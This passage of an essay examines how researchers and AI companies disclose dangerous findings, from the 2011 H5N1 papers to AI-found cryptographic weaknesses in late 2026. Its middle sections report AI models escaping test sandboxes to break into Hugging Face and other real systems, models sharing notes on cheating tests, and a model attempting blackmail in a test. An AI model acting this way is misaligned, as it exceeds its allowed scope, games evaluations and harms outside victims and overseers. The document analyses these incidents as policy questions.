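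An observer can use GPT-2 to set a starting estimate and still revise it when new evidence arrives. Suppose that in April 2026 a sceptic put the chance that Mythos was seriously dangerous at 20 percent, and thought that results like the AI Security Institute's were five times as likely if it was than if it wasn't. The sceptic should then have moved to 56 percent. A more trusting observer who started at 50 percent should have moved to 83 percent. They would still disagree, but by less. A sceptic who stayed at 20 percent because "they said the same about GPT-2" would be counting GPT-2 twice, once in the starting estimate and again as a reason to ignore the Institute's results.

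## When publishing is read as reckless

Critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of models they held back. Researchers who publish a dangerous result, or plan to, are more often accused of being careless with other people's safety. Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011, and the board that reviewed the papers published its votes and its members' reasons.

### The avian flu papers

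H5N1 avian flu rarely infects people, but it often kills those it infects. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December it recommended withholding key details because someone could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board still wanted the main finding published. Before this research, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

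National Academies' *Official Statements* lists a December 30 warning from the World Health Organization (WHO) that the research could undermine a new international framework for pandemic preparedness. At a WHO meeting in February 2012, experts discussed non-public data and the authors clarified their findings. Both teams then revised their papers.

The board met again in private on March 29 and 30. Its members questioned the authors and considered unpublished data on the virus in the wild, along with classified security information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

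| Question about Fouchier's paper | The twelve | The six |
|---|---|---|
| Could it help someone do harm soon? | No. The altered virus did not seem to both cause severe disease and spread through the air | Yes. It seemed to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original strain |
| Would the details help health officials? | Perhaps, in monitoring animals and people and in planning vaccines | Not soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, and watching for these changes could distract from others |
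| What about other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits would probably not be fully felt in the near term |

The case is a rare test of the claim that critics would agree with insiders if they had the same information. NIH (2012), the US health research agency, said the board had weighed clarified findings, expert advice, unpublished data and security information. Since the board changed its advice after receiving all this, its earlier fears may have come partly from missing information. But all eighteen members saw the same evidence, and although they came to agree about Kawaoka's paper, six still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The members disagreed about how valuable the details were and about a question of fact, namely how harmful the altered virus was.

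The reversal doesn't prove that the December advice was wrong, either. In March the board was judging revised versions of the papers. It also complained that there was no workable system for giving sensitive details only to people who needed them, so a member could have preferred restricted access and still voted to publish. Outsiders can't tell how much the classified information mattered.

Some of the people involved had an interest in the outcome. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, noted in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012) that his agency, which the board advises, had funded the research. *Nature*'s editor said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the journal was "delighted". A board that wanted to please its sponsor would hardly have asked for redactions first and then recorded six votes against publication,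 though a suspicious observer could call the review a formality.

The board's one limit on Fouchier was that he add nothing that would help someone build a virus that was both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between mammals. Michael Osterholm, a board member, told CTV News that some further work should be a candidate for the board's next review.

Both journals published the papers in mid-2012. Flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments because of the controversy, and 40 of them declared the pause over about a year after it began, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. Nobody has traced an outbreak to either paper, but that doesn't help much in judging the decision, since most small risks pass without harm.

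### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, was invited to speak at a conference about how such technology might be misused, Tech Brew (2022) reports. The company's software proposes molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, its scientists had it seek toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic.

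The team presented the result in Switzerland and then published it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022). They wanted to warn their own industry. King's College London (2022), where Filippa Lentzos works, called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that had not considered how others could repurpose their tools. The team made none of the molecules, and the paper left out the structures of the new ones.

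Critics can object that the paper drew attention to a misuse few people had considered. The company's own scientists had given it little thought before the invitation. This supports the objection, but it also supports the decision to publish, because people in the industry could hardly guard against a danger they had overlooked. Someone able to build such software could easily have had the same idea, so the paper was probably most useful to people who could use existing software but would never have thought to misuse it this way.

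Another objection is that the paper overstated the danger. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and someone would still have to make the substance and use it on people, as the title of Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* suggests. Known chemical weapons are already lethal, so a criminal has little need of new ones.

The two objections weaken each other, because if the list was of little use to a poisoner, announcing that it existed did little harm. A critic can still hold a milder version of both, that the paper frightened the public about new poisons and gave a few people a bad idea.

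The authors had seen the molecules and knew how little work it had taken to produce them, while critics had to take much of this on trust. But the authors didn't know whether the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted, because nobody had tested them. Their private information was therefore good evidence that the search was easy, but much weaker evidence that the results were dangerous.

Urbina and Ekins worked for the company, which gained a good deal of publicity. They disclosed their employment in the paper, and the other two authors reported no conflict of interest. The journal's reviewers included a drug design specialist and an AI ethicist, a sensible pairing because both the chemistry and the decision to publish needed judging.

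The team later briefed the White House science office, and Lentzos told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work could be a useful starting point for policy. The team also proposed ethics training for students and a code of conduct for companies, according to Hendrix of Tech Policy Press. These remedies are slow, but the team had no vendor to warn privately because the weakness was in a whole way of working.

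### Connor Leahy's change of mind

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full-size GPT-2. OpenAI was still releasing its own version in stages, and Leahy planned to publish his copy on July 1. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained it for about a week on Google's processors. He had already posted his code, samples of the model's writing, instructions for building the training data and a weaker model, and the full-size model was the main piece left to release.

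In *Addendum*, he also asked people for arguments that he was wrong and promised to change course if he found one convincing. He admitted there that his copy performed significantly worse than the original.

Staff at OpenAI and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, contacted the student and discussed his plan with him. Before the end of the month, he announced that he would not release the model. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he expected somebody to build a dangerous system eventually and thought researchers needed to have habits of caution by then. If one student could undo a laboratory's first attempt at restraint, other laboratories would have less reason to try.

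Readers disagreed about why Leahy had changed his mind. One sceptic called the decision purely symbolic and suspected that friendly attention from prominent people had swayed him. This reader guessed that if strangers had made the same arguments insultingly, Leahy would have released the model out of spite. Another reader accepted that status had probably played some part but thought it was not the main motive, because Leahy had published his reasoning in advance so that others could answer it.

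The guess about spite is plausible and a good argument for talking privately first. Someone who has been called reckless in public has to defend the plan or appear to give in. In a private conversation, Leahy could test a counterargument without committing to it, and OpenAI's staff could learn what he actually had. An observer who assumed he wanted fame or chaos would have had no reason to start that conversation.

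When talks are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker side was persuaded or pressured. OpenAI wanted its staged release to succeed, and Leahy was a student with no institution behind his project. His public explanation helped because readers could judge the arguments. Public criticism makes more sense when the researcher has ignored private warnings or when other people need to protect themselves immediately. Leahy had announced his release date weeks ahead, so his critics had time to talk to him first.

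This is only one case, and the arguments may not have been decisive. A copy that performs badly is less dangerous to release but also less useful, so Leahy had less to lose by holding it back.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen faced the same choice that August and published their copy. They explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they had reproduced much of OpenAI's work with no experience of language modelling, so many others could too. They also believed such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Leahy's restraint delayed a public copy by only about seven weeks, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest.

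A year later Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, the collective that published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in full. Anyone who had called him reckless in early June 2019, or cautious by the end of that month, would have had trouble predicting this.

### A repair before publication

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to screen each order for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a team led by Microsoft (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software did not reliably recognise them. The team did this on computers and made none of the harmful proteins.

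Unlike the toxic-molecule researchers, this team could report the weakness to companies that could help fix it. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team treated it like a software flaw, keeping it confidential while working on repairs with four DNA synthesis companies. The updated software caught far more of the redesigned sequences, though it still missed some. According to Microsoft, DNA companies around the world received the fix, and *Science* published the paper on October 2, 2025.

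The team then had to decide what to do with the data and methods. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the people the team consulted disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team chose restricted, tiered access, with the tightest controls on the most hazardous material. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit that runs the system. In effect, the team built the kind of mechanism that the flu board had said was missing in 2012.

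*Science* agreed to this arrangement, and Microsoft, which led the study, presents the modified peer review as a possible model for other risky work. Much of the evidence that it was well received comes from Microsoft itself. The advisers who wanted full transparency also had a fair concern, which the tiers only partly address. A sceptic must get approval to check how often the repaired software fails and on which proteins.

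Keeping the weakness confidential was also risky, because the AI tools were already public and somebody else could have found it while companies were still using unrepaired software. The team knew how far the repairs had got, but an outsider calling for faster publication would not have. Even after the repairs, the fix protects people only where companies screen their orders and keep the software up to date.

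### When companies report on themselves

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions, but at first it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

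Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced. The models had found a way out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and taken answers to the test from Hugging Face's database.

The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, says that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. One model obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reported that Meta had also disclosed an incident by August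 11.

Both companies withheld some information. OpenAI promised a technical report once it finished its review. Anthropic said it would release one lightly redacted transcript within a week but could not yet release others without exposing the organisations affected. Both were also arranging for METR to examine what had happened.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list questions that OpenAI's first account left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had and how long the company took to notice. Without those answers, outsiders could not tell how much of the break-in was due to an unusually capable model and how much to a weak barrier.

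### Candour, advertising or negligence

One expert told Scientific American (2026) that other companies might have been less forthcoming than OpenAI, and Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing. David Krueger, who founded a group that wants to end the race to build human-replacing AI, objected to the praise. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," he said, as Common Dreams reported.

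Others saw the story as an advertisement for OpenAI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had attacked one of its partners, and law enforcement was involved. He gave more weight to the suggestion that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubted that any benefit outweighed the risk.

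OpenAI's announcement gives that suggestion some support. It called the incident "unprecedented", mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. But OpenAI could hardly have invented the attack for publicity, since Hugging Face had detected and disclosed it before knowing whose model was involved. Hugging Face had its own message to promote. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety depends on openness, which is the basis of Hugging Face's business.

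The press made the story more dramatic. Newport collected early coverage that included "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and a joke about *The Terminator*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" because the models had been pursuing a task OpenAI gave them. TechCentral.ie similarly argued that the "escape" was due to a bug in one program. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, disagreed, telling Scientific American that hacking another company was plainly outside what the models were meant to do.

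If Khlaaf is right, the models look less remarkable and OpenAI looks more careless, because a company that sets a hacking task has to keep the hacking inside the test. Other evidence also suggests carelessness. Stephen Casper of Harvard inferred from one of OpenAI's posts that the company had not previously monitored an agent's whole sequence of actions. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that models had begun exchanging notes that spring on how to cheat in tests. OpenAI says its security team did spot the activity behind the Hugging Face attack.

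Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incidents. It acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. It blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The same post listed differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favoured Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic's newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real, though the company warned that three incidents were too few to support firm conclusions about this.

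A company can therefore be negligent in monitoring its models, report the failure honestly and still word the report to flatter itself.

The disclosures also differ as evidence of candour. OpenAI reported an attack that the victim had already made public and was investigating, so OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer, although only by not telling the victims. But Anthropic decided to search only after OpenAI's announcement, which is a good reason to value that announcement whatever OpenAI's motives were.

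### Does blame discourage disclosure?

People raised this worry before any of the break-ins. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) suggested that the backlash could make other companies less forthcoming, and noted that OpenAI and Google had already delayed some of their own safety reports. The backlash cannot have caused those delays, because they came first. In the summer of 2026 three large companies disclosed incidents within weeks of one another despite hostile headlines. This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, though nobody knows how many companies found something and didn't disclose it.

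Arnold and Llerena examined reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires deception of the developer and evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena also warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that report face more scrutiny than those that don't.

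Suppose a break-in would bring a fine of $10 million, and a company that hides it has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Hiding it then costs $1 million on average, and reporting it costs $10 million. To make reporting cheaper, a regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $90 million for concealment. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the added penalty would only have to exceed $10 million. Halving the fine for companies that report themselves would also help, but with a 10 percent chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would still have to exceed $40 million.

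These invented figures leave out reputation, which no regulator controls. They also hold only if the company knows about the break-in. A company that fears blame may prefer not to look, and Anthropic found its incidents only by searching more than 141,000 records. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) adds that employees need to be able to raise concerns before an incident becomes a crisis.

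Disclosure doesn't excuse the company. The people whose systems were broken into suffered the same harm whether or not the company reported it, and a company that could escape responsibility by publishing a blog post would have less reason to secure its tests. Observers can give the company credit for the report and still blame it for the poor monitoring described there. The report should make them less suspicious that the company hides things, but it shouldn't improve their opinion of how the company ran its tests.

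Freedman and Hadfield (2026) take this position in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They say OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit, but that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system." They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to check companies' safety measures. Freedman runs a group that promotes this approach. In the example above, outside inspection would raise the chance of discovery, so less would depend on a company's willingness to confess.

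OpenAI itself asked for stricter rules that August. It wanted the law to require stronger security, as well as monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing (Fortune, 2026). Such rules would have covered the failure OpenAI had just disclosed. They would also apply to its competitors, some of which might find them harder to afford.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. Legal experts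 doubt that its powers cover the two incidents, since both happened during tests and the EU's AI Act exempts research.

Other companies will be watching how the Commission explains any fine. If it penalises poor risk assessment and publicly credits prompt reporting, a company with a similar incident would still have a reason to come forward. If the companies that reported themselves are just the easiest to fine, the next company may conclude that it should keep quiet.

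## When only part of a discovery is disclosed: the cryptography findings of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It did not publish a separate set of weaknesses it had found in encryption that people already use. OpenAI had found such weaknesses too. Both companies reported their findings to the US government, and by December 8 neither had said which algorithms the weaknesses affect.

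Many people treated the lattice papers and the undisclosed weaknesses as one story, and so they drew false conclusions about both.

### How the rumours began

According to Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results that an unreleased model had produced. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an article written by AI, relays his account. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) confirms that several of the group's members received results on November 16.

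According to Drake, Anthropic planned to publish on Wednesday, November 25, but moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving and then to Monday, November 30. In the meantime, the *Nature* story appeared, as did the cryptic post about the review group's website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel finds it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice fed the speculation. The Information's newsletter, *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, also reports that employees had been posting vague remarks and that researchers claimed to have seen the findings.

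That weekend Elon Musk wrote that a "few people" had told him an AI lab could break RSA-2048. RSA is an older encryption method that protects much of the internet. Less than two weeks earlier, researchers had used AI to find a critical flaw in the programming language Java, and companies rushing to fix it had caused widespread outages (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). That episode made it easy to believe another disaster was coming.

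The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a result, tried to correct the rumour by posting that the result was "very significant" but did not concern RSA (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The correction was accurate, but a reader who did not know what the result did concern could easily have found his post more alarming than silence.

Drake blamed accidental leaks, not ill intent. He thought too many people had been in the review circle and that they should have used an encrypted messaging app instead of Slack, an office chat program.

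### Why the published attack is not a practical threat

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, where the right point is very hard to find. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use grids with a repeating structure, which makes them efficient but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Anthropic's model found a way to exploit this pattern that would require a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

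The discovery concerns how fast the number of steps an attack takes grows as the encryption gets bigger. In an example with invented formulas, an older attack takes 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the size of each repeating part of the grid, and a new attack takes 2^(16 × (log₂ *n*)²) steps.

| Size *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,024 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,600 steps |
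| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,304 steps |

The new attack requires an impractical amount of computation at a size of 256, but that amount grows so slowly that at 4,096 the attack requires less than the older one. Computer scientists call such an algorithm "galactic" because it outperforms the alternatives only on problems too large to matter in practice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep this size, *n*, at 256. Their stronger versions add more repeating parts without making each part bigger, so they never reach the sizes at which an attack like this would require less computation.

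CIRG estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations (a 1 followed by about 301 zeros) against even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation, but still far more than anyone has.

The group still expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Drake said that Anthropic's estimate of the number of operations the attack needs had dropped from about 2^10,000 to 2^1,000 before publication, which supports that expectation. However, the number would have to fall by a further factor of more than 2^800 to approach 2^128, a common target for secure encryption.

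The other three papers support the security of lattice systems without the repeating structure, and Anthropic said it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, and to combine methods based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried, since failed attacks are useful evidence too.

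Computers had checked the proofs, but Knodel observes that a verified proof may not have the security consequences people attribute to it. The software could confirm how the attack's computing requirements grow, but somebody still had to work out what that meant for ML-KEM at the size people actually use. That work was the group's main contribution.

Anthropic did not announce a break. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the company as writing that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It also reports a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers are years away and that RSA was unaffected. Both points were fair replies to the rumours, but Anthropic's announcement had not contradicted either.

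### The warning about something else

On December 2, two days after the papers appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the White House's cyber office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, issued a joint warning. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice.

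The agencies did not say whether they meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin noticed two signs that they may not have. The NSA had written of "companies" in the plural, and it still recommended the lattice standards that Anthropic's published attack targeted.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals. His confirmation is only partly independent of the American warning, because his agency learned of the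 discovery from its US partner.

Later that day NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, published a short statement, which the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian summarises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and that it would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older methods. Soghoian complains that NIST's assurance about its standards seems to cover only the lattice papers and that the agency did not address the undisclosed weaknesses.

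On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

### Working out the missing name

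Specialists did not wait for the companies. Within hours of the NSA's warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*|

After reading the agency's guidance line by line, one observer concluded that someone had probably broken or seriously weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, the most common kind of elliptic-curve cryptography.

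1. The NSA described a significant threat but mentioned no progress in building quantum computers. The attack therefore probably runs on ordinary ones.
2. The NSA told operators to look for a list of methods in their systems. The list covered the popular 256-bit curves, including one called P-256, but not the larger curve P-384.
3. The NSA accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes, so it presumably did not think that either was in immediate trouble.
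4. The NSA allowed a hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit curve, which it had previously advised against. Valsorda took this as a sign of haste, because the hybrid is already widely available.

Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended list a decade earlier, so the curve's absence was weak evidence of a new break. Garrett (2026) similarly explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, and that leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

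They are right that the list is little evidence that anyone had just weakened P-256, since the NSA would probably have flagged it anyway. The change of policy on hybrids is better evidence of urgency, but it doesn't show which algorithm is weak.

On December 3, Google's Chrome team announced that from March 15, 2027, the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. The same day, Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) collects both items, along with an anonymous claim about another 256-bit curve, Curve25519. Chrome's plan is some evidence of a problem with P-256, because Google will have to deal with the disruption if the change is unnecessary, though the company had already been speeding up its move to post-quantum methods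 since March.

Schneier warned that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from other people. They call a system broken if any attack on it takes fewer steps than expected, and for P-256 the expected number is about 2^128. An attack of 2^100 steps would be a historic discovery, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. The same machine could complete an attack of 2^80 steps in two weeks.

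Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, noted on December 5 that the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days. Specific rumours are easier to test but not necessarily better supported. Security writers were reading and citing one another, especially Valsorda, so five posts that name P-256 may rest on one inference and one leak. Even Schneier's source could have been repeating Valsorda's reasoning.

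People with apparent inside knowledge disagreed about the urgency. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote a post that began "Do not ignore this," quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He said his company had been briefed and that readers should assume RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Shostack (2026) writes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

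| Inference | What observers based it on | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The forthcoming papers break RSA | Musk's post and other rumours | Refuted on November 30 |
| The delays and the review group's website signal a catastrophe | A release date that moved twice; a site promising a statement | Refuted: the group found no practical break |
| Anthropic has an important result | Employees' posts; researchers who had seen it | Confirmed, but the posts did not show how dangerous it was |
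| The US warning is about something other than the lattice papers | The plural "companies"; unchanged advice on lattice standards | Confirmed on December 3 and 5 |
| The undisclosed weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | The NSA's guidance, Chrome's plan, Schneier's source | Open, with substantial indirect evidence |
| They affect RSA | Prince's advice | Open, though the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap |
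| The attack runs on ordinary computers | No mention of progress in quantum computing | Open |
| The NSA already knew of the weakness | Its decision to drop P-256 in 2015 | Open |

The last inference is Wang's (2026) suspicion, in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, that the NSA exploited the weakness until AI made it impossible to keep secret. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts slightly against this, but the NSA would not necessarily have told its British partner. The companies' remark that the weaknesses "have always existed" is not evidence either way, because a mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

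### Two opposite mistakes

People who announced in November that AI had broken RSA were wrong about the papers. The discovery of other weaknesses does not make them right unless their sources were describing those weaknesses in garbled form, which outsiders cannot yet determine.

Others saw that the lattice papers were harmless but wrongly dismissed the whole affair as hype. Within two days, the US agencies had revealed that there were more findings. On December 2, Sabin (2026) avoided both mistakes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, writing that the earlier rumours had proved overblown but that the NSA's warning might point to undisclosed breakthroughs.

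The sceptics had reason to worry less on November 30, but only somewhat. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that an AI company was hiding a serious weakness in current encryption. Suppose also that rumours like those in November had an 80 percent chance of appearing if a company was hiding one, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. On hearing the rumours, the observer should have raised the estimate to 47 percent.

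Then the lattice papers appeared and offered another explanation for the rumours. If leaks about the papers alone had an 80 percent chance of producing such rumours, and leaks about both sets of findings had a 90 percent chance, the observer's estimate should have fallen back to 11 percent, almost exactly where it started. The papers explained the rumours, but they were not evidence that the companies had found nothing else, so going from 47 percent to zero was a mistake.

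The publicity explanation also fits the undisclosed weaknesses poorly. The government announced them before the companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI had dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as marketing, yet in December the two rivals signed the same statement. The companies may have welcomed the attention, but the discoveries also led to proposals for government control of their research.

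### Who should control the research

Reuters described those proposals in a December 6 report, which Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with AI in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

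The same sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. As recently as July, Anthropic had published two attacks found by Claude Mythos, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Green (2026) discusses them in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*.

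The Information separately reported on November 30 that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Who asked for the pauses is in dispute. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the agency was pushing back on reports that it had requested one.

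Soghoian mainly objects that the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American secrets, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses to itself. He wants NIST to speak for the government, and he wants cryptographers to receive briefings they can discuss freely. As he understands it, the people who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they broke that promise. If he is right, observers can't infer from their silence that they agree with the government or that the news is worse than officials admit.

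He also thinks a ban on research would fail because foreign companies would continue the work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. The other warned that foreign cryptographers could find their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

The conflict of interest that Soghoian describes is real, but it does not prove bad faith. An agency that wanted to keep exploiting a weakness in common encryption would have a strong reason not to tell everyone to replace that encryption. The NSA could still have gained from a delay, and anyone who has recorded old encrypted messages may be able to read them later. Soghoian also writes that the NSA "has already shut down" the companies' research. Reuters reported only that the companies paused it on request, and the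 agency disputes even that.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues that companies should take care over disclosing results when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research because that will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, so less research would also leave people less sure of the replacement systems. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, and so benefits from public confidence in cryptography. The argument can hold without that confidence, because it applies equally to systems that turn out to be breakable.

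Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement to defend their testing. One day later, Reuters reported that both had stopped such work. If so, they were publicly defending research that they either were not free to continue at the time or had chosen not to continue. Altman said on a podcast on December 6 that the government was right to decide how companies do this work and "who sees what when". He has reasons to say so, since his company depends on the government's goodwill, but he may also believe it.

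The US government has tried to control cryptography before. According to int08h, in the 1980s the NSA sought a committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and one programmer found that he could export a book of source code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government eased those rules in 2000. The export rules restricted the spread of encryption, while the NSA's reported proposals would restrict research into breaking it. In both cases the government was trying to contain mathematics that people abroad could also work out.

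### Waiting, hinting and naming

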